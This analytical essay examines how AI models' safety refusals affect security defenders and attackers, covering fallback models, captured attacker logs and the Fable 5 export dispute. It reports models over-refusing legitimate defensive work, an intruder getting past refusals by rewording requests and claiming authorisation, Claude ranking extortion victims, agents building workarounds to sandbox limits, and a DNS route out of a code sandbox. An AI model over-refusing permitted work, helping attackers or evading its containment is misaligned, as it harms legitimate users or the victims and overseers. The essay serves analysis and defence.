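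Someone who knows the right answer has to judge whether a model's answer is correct. A malware analyst at the security company G DATA (2026) reports that some researchers regularly ask a chatbot to unscramble malicious code and treat the result as fact, although they know that some of it is probably made up. They do it because it's easy. A test scored that carelessly would favour whichever model sounds most confident.

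Trying each case several times is better than trying it once. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined prompts that a small DeepSeek model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. The first sentence of the model's reasoning largely determined whether it refused, and first sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results.

Testing a model on thirty cases gives only a rough refusal rate. If it refuses 12 of them, its true rate on such work could be anywhere from about 25% to 58%. If it refuses none, the true rate could still be almost 10%. Thirty cases are enough to distinguish a model that usually refuses from one that rarely does, but not to rank two similar models.

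### How much a fallback model adds

Suppose all of a team's tasks are legitimate. A hosted model refuses 40% of them and solves 80% of the rest, while an open-weight model refuses 2% and solves 60% of the rest. These numbers are invented.

- Hosted model alone: 0.60 × 0.80 = 48%
- Open-weight model alone: 0.98 × 0.60 = 58.8%
- Hosted model first, open-weight model on refusal: 48% + 0.40 × 58.8% ≈ 71.5%

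The order of the models matters. If the open-weight model goes first, the hosted one receives only the 2% of tasks that the open-weight model refuses, and the total barely rises.

| Arrangement | Solved | Answered wrongly | Refused by every model tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted only | 48.0% | 12.0% | 40.0% |
| Open-weight only | 58.8% | 39.2% | 2.0% |
| Hosted, then open-weight | 71.5% | 27.7% | 0.8% |
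| Open-weight, then hosted | 59.8% | 39.4% | 0.8% |

Using the hosted model first, with a fallback model for the tasks it refuses, gives the best total but more than doubles the wrong answers compared with using the hosted model alone. Many tasks that would have ended in a visible refusal instead end in a mistake that somebody has to notice, so a team that adds a fallback model needs to do more checking.

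*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for uncertain answers. Models trained to different levels of caution tried logic puzzles in turn, starting with the most cautious, and a puzzle went to the next model whenever one answered "don't know". The share of puzzles without an answer fell from 33% to under 1%. Those models held back when they were likely to be wrong, but a safety refusal does not show whether the model could have done the task.

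### When refusals aren't independent

The 71.5% figure is based on the assumptions that refusals are unrelated to task difficulty and that one model's refusals are unrelated to the other's. Neither is likely to be quite true. Building an exploit, for example, is harder than reading a log and more likely to trigger a filter.

If the open-weight model still solves 58.8% of all tasks but only 40% of those the hosted model refuses, the combination solves 48% + 0.40 × 40% = 64%, and its lead over the open-weight model alone falls from 12.7 points to 5.2. If the open-weight model solves only 27% of the refused tasks, the lead disappears. To reach 58.8% overall, it would then have to solve 80% of the tasks the hosted model accepts, the same rate as the hosted model.

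Overlapping refusals hardly matter in this example because the open-weight model refuses so little. Even if it refused only tasks that the hosted model had also refused, the total would be 70.8%. Overlap matters much more if the fallback is a second hosted model. Two such models, each refusing 40% of tasks and solving 80% of the rest, would together solve 67.2% if their refusals were independent, but only 48% if they refused the same tasks. Two models from one provider can block the same work, as Hugging Face found with Claude Opus and Fable.

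The team can avoid most of this guesswork with a private test. It can give the fallback model the cases the first model refused and count how many the fallback model solves.

### Small rates in long tasks

An agent may make dozens of requests to complete one job. If each request has an independent 2% chance of being refused, the agent will get through 50 requests without a refusal in about 36% of runs (0.98⁵⁰). Raising that to 90% would require a refusal rate of about 0.2% per request. A test of 30 single questions can't distinguish between those two rates, so the team has to test agents on whole jobs.

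Refusals within a run probably aren't independent either, because a log that triggers a filter stays in the conversation and can trigger it again at the next step. In the extreme case, 2% of runs would have a refusal at every step and the rest would have none, but the average refusal rate per step would still be 2%.

The harness also determines how much one refusal disrupts a run. In the tests by Davidovich and colleagues, a refusal from Anthropic always ended the run, while OpenAI's route tried again after an interruption. Safety filters affected 98 runs, about 1% of the total, and lowered no model's success rate by more than 2.2 points. Most of the tasks were ordinary computing work. A team with similar tasks may find a fallback model isn't worth the trouble, but a team that writes proofs of concept will probably want one.

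### Dividing the work

With its results in hand, the team can write down which model takes which task. Here is one possible plan for a small security team that has vetted access to a hosted model and can run an open-weight one:

| Task | First choice | If the model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a log database | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
| Reading raw attack logs that contain live passwords | Self-hosted open-weight model | An analyst, by hand |
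| Reviewing the team's own code | Hosted model | Open-weight model, for the blocked files |
| Demonstrating a flaw on the team's test server | Hosted model with vetted access | Open-weight model, after a check of the scope |
| Looking up a suspicious file | Small local model with lookup tools | Ordinary lookup service |

The last task may hardly need a language model. Bruneau, who writes for the SANS Internet Storm Center, compared a local Gemma 4 model's analysis of file hashes (short codes that identify files) with results from VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus products. He found Gemma's summary useful if the model had the right tools, but VirusTotal gave the immediate risk rating.

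The plan should also specify what triggers a switch. A refusal is the obvious trigger, but an outage or an hour without progress might count too. Cisco Talos describes a gateway, a program between the analysts and the models, that detects refusals and reroutes the refused requests to a smaller model under the team's control. A team that knows the hosted model refuses a certain kind of task can send such tasks straight to the other model.

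### Silent failures and lost context

A gateway can reroute only the refusals it detects. If the gateway in the worked example misses a quarter of them, the combination solves 65.6% of tasks instead of 71.5%. Worse, a tenth of all tasks could be recorded as finished even though no model did them.

A fallback can also fail to start. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* checked whether Opus 4.8 had taken over when Fable 5 refused, and found that it never had, because all 1,945 refused items came back under Fable 5's name. Davidovich and colleagues had the fallback switched on, and Opus 4.8 handled 29.9% of the requests they sent to Fable 5, so the results labeled as Fable 5's come from both models.

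The gateway should check which model answered, why it stopped, and whether it produced the expected work. If an agent was supposed to sort 17,000 log entries, counting the sorted entries will show whether it did. These checks don't catch vague advice that avoids the question, so the team might also mix a few cases with known answers into the daily work.

When a team switches models in the middle of a job, it has to decide what to hand over. The full conversation may be too long for the fallback model, and the attack code in it may have caused the refusal. A summary is shorter, but it can present the first model's guesses as facts. The handover also has to include what has already been done, or the fallback model may repeat a change to a live firewall. According to Talos, the main drawback of this arrangement is the difficulty of keeping the two models' interpretations of a request consistent.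 DeGrazia, more optimistically, writes that many forensic workflows can move seamlessly between local and commercial models. That is plausible for summarising a log, but less so for an investigation that is already 100 steps long.

It helps to keep the state of the job outside any model, in a case file that lists the evidence, each finding with its source, the actions taken so far and the limits of the job. The fallback model can then start from that file and the original evidence.

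### Preparing before an incident

Four days after Hugging Face disclosed that its log analysis had been blocked, a self-hosting guide on its website, *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), urged every enterprise security team to prepare for the same problem. The advice is sound, but Hugging Face also earns money from hosting open-weight models. Its *GLM-5.2-NVFP4* page offers the model on eight rented processors for $22 an hour, with an option to shut down when idle. A monthly drill would cost little at that price, but the evidence would leave the team's own machines, which defeats one purpose of self-hosting.

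SANS Internet Storm Center, which doesn't sell a hosting service, gives similar advice in *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. A team that plans to use a commercial model in an emergency should first test it on real malicious material and also keep a local or open-weight option. Vincent Schmalbach, a software developer, suggests testing the whole process in an isolated exercise to check whether the hosted service accepts the material, whether the fallback model can handle the volume of text, and where the prompts and answers end up.

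The downloads also have to happen early, because a team under attack may disconnect its network. Tracecat, which makes software for automating security work, tells customers who will run their systems offline to copy everything to internal storage first, including the software and the model's weights, settings and tokenizer, which splits text into units the model can process. It also tells them to check that the model loads before disconnecting.

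Talos suggests that teams without suitable hardware rent dedicated machines from a company that adds no filters of its own, though such capacity is often scarce. Its most speculative idea is a model that a whole industry pays for and governs together. The members would have to agree on rules for its use, and they would all need it at once in an attack on the whole industry.

The team should repeat its test whenever it changes a model or harness, and every month or so for hosted models, since providers can change them without notice.

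### What stays fixed when the model changes

A penetration tester needs written authorisation from the system's owner that names the targets, the dates and the permitted actions. Switching from a hosted model that refuses a request to an open-weight one that complies does not change what the tester is authorised to do.

The team should enforce the scope of the work outside the model, so that the same limits apply whichever model is running. Davidovich and colleagues built their restrictions into the operating system and didn't tell the agents about them. Under the strictest limits, agents tried something the system blocked in a third of the runs. On two tasks that the researchers studied closely, the extra cost came almost entirely from agents building workarounds. This persistence is useful when a package is missing, but it becomes a risk when an agent reaches the edge of a client's network.

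Isolating an agent takes more than blocking websites. The SANS Internet Storm Center recommends keeping agents away from working passwords and the open internet, and warns about less obvious ways out. In early 2026 the security company Check Point showed that the environment where ChatGPT runs code blocked ordinary web traffic but still allowed DNS queries, which look up website addresses. Check Point used those queries to send data out and commands back in. OpenAI fixed the flaw in February.

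Logs should record every prompt, tool command, refusal and switch between models, along with the model's name and version, and be stored where the agent can't alter them. A person should approve any change to a live system and check important findings against the evidence, especially those from the fallback model, which makes more mistakes in the worked example.

### When the refusal was right

A refusal can be the first sign that an agent is on the wrong server, that an instruction planted in a file has hijacked it, or that an employee is misusing it. A gateway that reroutes every refusal sends these requests to a model that is less likely to refuse them.

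Frequent over-refusal makes this worse. Suppose a team sends 1,000 requests a month, and 10 of them go beyond what anyone has authorised. The hosted model refuses 9 of those 10 and 396 (40%) of the other 990. Only 9 of its 405 refusals, or about 2%, are justified, so analysts will soon learn to ignore them all.

The gateway could instead reroute a request automatically only if it matches an approved job, target and type of action. If this rule covers 380 of the 396 legitimate requests and none of the other nine, a person has to review 25 refusals a month, more than a third of which are justified. The reviewer can approve the rerouting, correct the request or stop the job.

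## Do refusals hold back attackers more than defenders?

On tasks that open-weight models can already do, refusals by hosted models probably hinder defenders more than they hinder a determined attacker. On harder tasks, refusals may still give defenders more time. The evidence can't answer the question conclusively, because attackers who give up after a refusal leave almost no record.

TechRadar quotes a short version of the argument from Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London. He says that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers keep capable models "creates an asymmetric disadvantage". The argument has three premises:

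1. Attackers can get models that won't refuse them.
2. Those models are good enough for the attackers' purposes.
3. Defenders can't get equal help.

If all three hold for the same task, a refusal slows the defender but not the attacker. Often at least one doesn't hold. For example, hosted models rarely refuse to search logs, so defenders can get help with that.

The Hugging Face case is weaker support than it first seemed. When Hugging Face wrote in its disclosure that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy", it did not yet know that the attacker was an OpenAI model under test. The case shows that a defender was blocked, but not which models criminals can get.

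### What one attacker's logs show

Better evidence about criminals comes from a server that an intruder had taken over and was using as a base. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* (OALABS Research, June 2026) describes what malware analysts found there. The intruder had installed Claude Code and Codex on the server, so the logs preserved the prompts, the tools used and the models' reasoning. OALABS collected more than 1,000 sessions and evidence of breaches at at least 14 companies.

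In those sessions, Codex raised one policy violation and Claude raised nine. The intruder claimed throughout to be doing authorised testing, and got past the rare blocks by rewording the request. In one session Claude estimated how much ransom the stolen data might bring and ranked the victims in a report titled "Goldmine". The OALABS analysts also ran into several policy violations when they used Claude to build a tool for sorting these logs.

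Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the intruder had little skill and wrote many vague prompts, and that Claude filled in the gaps by researching exposed services, writing exploit code and collecting data.

The intruder and the analysts had very different experiences, but the difference can't be measured because OALABS doesn't say how many sessions its own tool took. The intruder had ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, a rate of under 1%. The intruder also used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, and OALABS acknowledges that these older models may have been more willing to help. If the analysts used a newer Claude model, they probably faced stricter filters.

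The count may also miss some refusals, since a model can decline in its own words without recording a policy violation. The intruder's copy of Claude Code came from a hacked software developer and included months of the developer's harmless sessions. If the total includes those sessions, the intruder's own refusal rate was higher than it appears. Most importantly, all the attacks came from one operation, so even 1,000 sessions are weak evidence about attackers in general.

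### A wider collection, and what it leaves out

In August 2026, Cisco Talos studied logs from many more people, which it found on machines whose owners had exposed the logs by mistake. Most of these attackers got what they wanted from the models, usually just by claiming they were allowed to do the work.

Some operators did meet resistance. A Spanish-speaking operator looking for flaws in apps on the messaging service Telegram argued at length with a model that refused, then switched to an uncensored one that did the work quickly. The operation later copied a database of over 1,300 users. Another operator, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 hacked Android televisions, wanted a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model delivered a basic version before it began to object more and more strongly.

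Talos also found what appeared to be a legitimate researcher, with a written list of permitted targets, whose model helped with more than 40 findings without trouble. Talos gives no total number of refusals for either group, so these cases don't show how often models refuse each one.

Both sets of logs omit the attackers for whom refusals worked best. Someone who asks for malware, gets two refusals and gives up never breaks into a server or leaves a log there for analysts to find. To see how much this can matter, suppose 100 people try to use a hosted model for attacks. Sixty give up after two refused sessions each, and the other 40 run 25 sessions each, with ten refusals among them.

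| | Sessions | Refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 who continued | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| The 60 who gave up | 120 | 120 | 100% |
| Everyone | 1,120 | 130 | 12% |

Analysts who recover logs only from the 40 attackers who continued would see a refusal rate of 1% and might conclude that refusals do nothing, even though refusals had stopped 60% of the would-be attackers. The logs would look the same if nobody had given up, so analysts can't use them to determine whether refusals stopped anyone.

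The logs also leave out careful attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers Talos studied mostly used closed models. That may partly reflect where Talos looked, since its collection included histories from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

### Are unrestricted models good enough?

Cheaper models are probably good enough for routine attacks. CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* describes tests by XBOW, which builds AI systems for penetration testing. XBOW found that cheaper models, including GLM-5.2, now perform strongly on many hacking tasks. Six months earlier, such models struggled with moderately complex ones. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, says that users can afford to give a cheap model more time, which sometimes lets it overtake a leading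 one.

Repetition helps an attacker a great deal. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰). The failures matter only if the victim notices them, and an attacker with thousands of targets can ignore those who notice. One French-speaking operator in the Talos logs had a list of 9,180 internet hosts and collected data from 54 of them, or 0.6%.

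In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues that the intruder in the OALABS case could now do as well running Qwen 3.6 locally. OALABS makes a similar guess about Kimi. Both claims are plausible, but neither Uren nor OALABS reran the attacks with an open-weight model. The intruder relied on Claude for skills they lacked, and Talos found that novices struggle to build much beyond basic tools. A weaker model might have left gaps the intruder couldn't fill.

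The answer is less clear for the most advanced work. Kimi K3 couldn't complete a browser exploit in the July tests, but GLM-5.3, whose refusals are easy to bypass, has since built some. The research group Epoch AI also used GLM-5.3 to make a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox.

### Can defenders get the same help?

Defenders can download the same open-weight models as attackers, and both need several expensive processors to run GLM-5.2 privately. Attackers may get computing power more easily because they can steal it. Talos found signs that some were using hijacked company accounts instead of paying for their own.

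Refusals that depend on what people say about themselves are also easier for dishonest users to get around. An attacker can invent whatever story works, while an honest tester can only tell the truth, which sometimes makes a model more likely to refuse. According to Soni and Singh, writing for Reuters, attackers in recent breaches tricked models by presenting their work as defensive. This has made AI companies wary of easing their safeguards, which also restrict honest users.

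Vetted access narrows the gap for teams that qualify and apply early enough. But the third premise still holds for a small team that needs a working exploit, can't pass the checks and can't afford to self-host a model. It is false for most log searches and much ordinary code review, so the claim that refusals leave defenders without help is too broad.

### What refusals and hosted services achieve

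Even refusals that eventually fail can delay attackers. In Cisco Talos's own logs, the Spanish-speaking operator lost time arguing with a model, and the one with the televisions had to keep persuading the model to fix its own tool. These examples contradict Talos's earlier article on the "safety penalty", which said the adversary faces none of it. Such delays should matter most for novices, who can't do the work themselves.

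Current filters may also block more than the captured logs show. Anthropic said in June 2026 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Fable refused every hacking challenge in the test by Kassianik and colleagues. An intruder who got through 1,000 sessions with Opus 4.5 might accomplish little with Fable, although legitimate testers face the same refusals.

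Hosted services also let providers detect misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic caught the campaign too late to protect every victim, but no provider could have noticed it if the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines.

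Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, thinks such monitoring used to deter attackers. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe compares using a hosted model to hiding in a panopticon, a prison where the guards can see every cell. An attacker who fooled the model still risked exposing targets and methods later. Saxe thinks GLM-5.2 removed that risk because it was the first open-weight model widely accepted as capable of long tasks.

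However, a provider can detect attackers without refusing their requests. It could answer more security questions and still log them, look for patterns and ban abusers. But refusing withholds help before anyone has confirmed an attack. Bans also push some attackers elsewhere. Talos reports that state-sponsored groups moved to self-hosted models after providers banned them.

If the best hosted models can find flaws that freely available ones can't, the remaining benefit of restricting them is that defenders get a few months to make repairs before open-weight models catch up. How much those months help depends on whether the defenders' model finds the same flaws that attackers will find later. In Vercel's code-review test, GPT-5.6 Sol found 71 of 231 known flaws and Kimi K3 found 34. If the two sets overlapped only by chance, an owner who fixed all 71 would still leave about 24 of K3's 34 unfixed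 (34 × 160/231). The overlap is probably larger than that, because some flaws are easier for every model to find, but the published totals don't show how large it is.

### Who argues what

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants powerful models without restrictions to be available to all defenders, "not just a few selected ones". He told Forlini that attackers "obviously don't respect any guardrails" and that open models are the fastest way to give defenders equal tools. The best reply is that open models are also available to every attacker, including those who lack the skill to manage without them.

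David Sacks said in July that American developers shouldn't limit tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. His argument is persuasive for routine work, where a refusal withholds very little. It is less persuasive for a full browser exploit, which K3 would attempt but couldn't complete. Lokmat Times' *AI is changing cyber offense and defense* reports that Sacks himself wanted defenders to get models like Mythos before attackers did, and expected all the leading models, including China's, to match it within about six months.

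Cisco Talos wants each organisation to control its own safeguards. Nick Biasini, one of its senior researchers, told Axios that companies shouldn't trust the guardrails built into models, though he conceded that models also have to serve professional vulnerability researchers. The advice is sound for a company that can afford its own safeguards, but it doesn't help a provider with millions of unknown users decide which requests to refuse.

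Saxe would go further and spread the best hosted models among defenders and security vendors, even if attackers sometimes get access too. But attackers may be quicker to use them, because a company has to test and install a fix on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one that is still exposed. Saxe answered in June that defenders were fixing newly found flaws far faster than attackers were exploiting them.

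That was before October, when a wave of critical flaws became public. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been released as an open-weight model in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level without causing obvious disaster. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by this but says he is nervous. He now thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He also notes that finding an exploit, as Epoch AI did in Firefox, is only one step in an attack.

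The best objection to Lambert's evidence is that it covers too little time. GLM-5.3 had been available for just over a month when he first made the argument, and victims can take longer than that to discover a break-in. The October disclosures don't settle the question either, because defenders with hosted models also find and publish flaws.

The UK AI Security Institute has focused more on measurement than on taking a position on refusals. It measured a lag of four to seven months, which supports the idea that defenders have a head start. But this doesn't establish whether defenders use the head start well or whether it justifies refusing their requests.

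Anthropic argues for layers of protection because it doesn't believe anyone can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It wants narrow jailbreaks to unlock little, broad ones to be hard to find, and monitoring to catch what gets through. Critics can respond with Anthropic's own evidence from June, when it had to defend a model that the US government wanted withdrawn.

### The action against Fable 5

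Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that three days later, the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't immediately check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody.

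The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws. Every model Anthropic later tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7.

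If that is right, withdrawing Fable didn't deny attackers anything in the report. The same reasoning counts against some of Anthropic's filters, since blocking a request doesn't protect anyone if Kimi will answer it. Anthropic defends these filters as a safety margin, but that defence works only if the margin also catches requests that attackers couldn't fulfil elsewhere. Anthropic's proposed scale similarly rates jailbreaks by how far they take a user beyond tools that are already available.

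In *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, security leaders objected to the withdrawal, calling it dangerous to take the best tools from defenders without a good reason. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter, after defenders had been without the model for 19 days. Anthropic says the filter blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

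### Rules for hosted and open-weight models

The government's role grew in July. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cites two people who said the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases. Platformer reports that the administration made limits on cyber capabilities a condition of releasing American models. If so, some of the refusals that defenders complain about come from government policy as well as developers' own policies.

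The formal rules are looser for open-weight models. In August, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) described a voluntary framework that asks developers to submit certain models for testing before release. It covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

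So the review covers models that a provider can monitor and withdraw, but exempts American open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released. The exemption may matter little while those models are well behind. If one catches up, the government will have no chance under this framework to test it before the weights are public. An article in Tech Policy Press opposes banning open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks.

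There is a separate dispute over Chinese open-weight models, mainly about whether their developers copied American models by training on those models' answers. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) reports that US officials threatened sanctions and Entity List designations in July, and that the Chinese government was considering export limits on its companies' models. According to Lawfare, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations warned the US government against broad restrictions.

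By mid-October the US had not acted on the threat. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found no new Entity List action over the copying allegations (Z.ai was already listed) and no blanket ban, though there were limits on government purchasing. A wider restriction would face legal obstacles. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks recent rulings have left the federal government little legal room to restrict open-weight models, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, notes that it is unclear whether weights count as protected speech.

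Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right points, but that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A ban now could make it legally risky for an American hospital or bank to use GLM-5.3, while a criminal who already has a copy would keep using it.

### Counts that would settle it

Providers could help most by publishing counts of the attack tasks and defensive tasks that the same safeguards block over the same period. They would also need to find out what happened after each block, because a task that someone finishes an hour later with another model has only been delayed. The numbers below are invented.

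| Over one month | Attack tasks | Defensive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 200 | 2,000 |
| Finished with another model | 180 | 1,200 |
| Never finished | 20 | 800 |

Here the safeguards prevent 20 attack tasks and 800 defensive ones. Leaving delays aside, they are worth having if preventing one attack task does more good than completing 40 defensive tasks. If only 100 of the blocked attack tasks could be finished elsewhere, the safeguards would prevent 100, and the break-even point would fall to eight defensive tasks. The answer therefore depends heavily on how good the attackers' alternatives are, and will change as open-weight models improve.

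It would be difficult to sort blocked requests into those from attackers and those from defenders, since an analyst and a malware writer can send identical ones. Reviewers could start with accounts whose purpose became clear later, such as those tied to a confirmed break-in or verified by an identity check. A provider could measure how much refusals slow defenders by comparing how long the same team takes on similar tasks before and after it gets vetted access.

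The effect on attackers is harder to measure, because a provider can't see what people do after they leave its service. Incident responders could supply some of the missing data by recording, for every break-in, whether the intruder used a hosted or an open-weight model and whether any model had refused. A provider could also relax its filters for a random sample of accounts on a low-risk task, such as writing a demonstration that only crashes a program, and check whether confirmed misuse rises. Unlike the captured logs, this trial would include people who give up when a model refuses.
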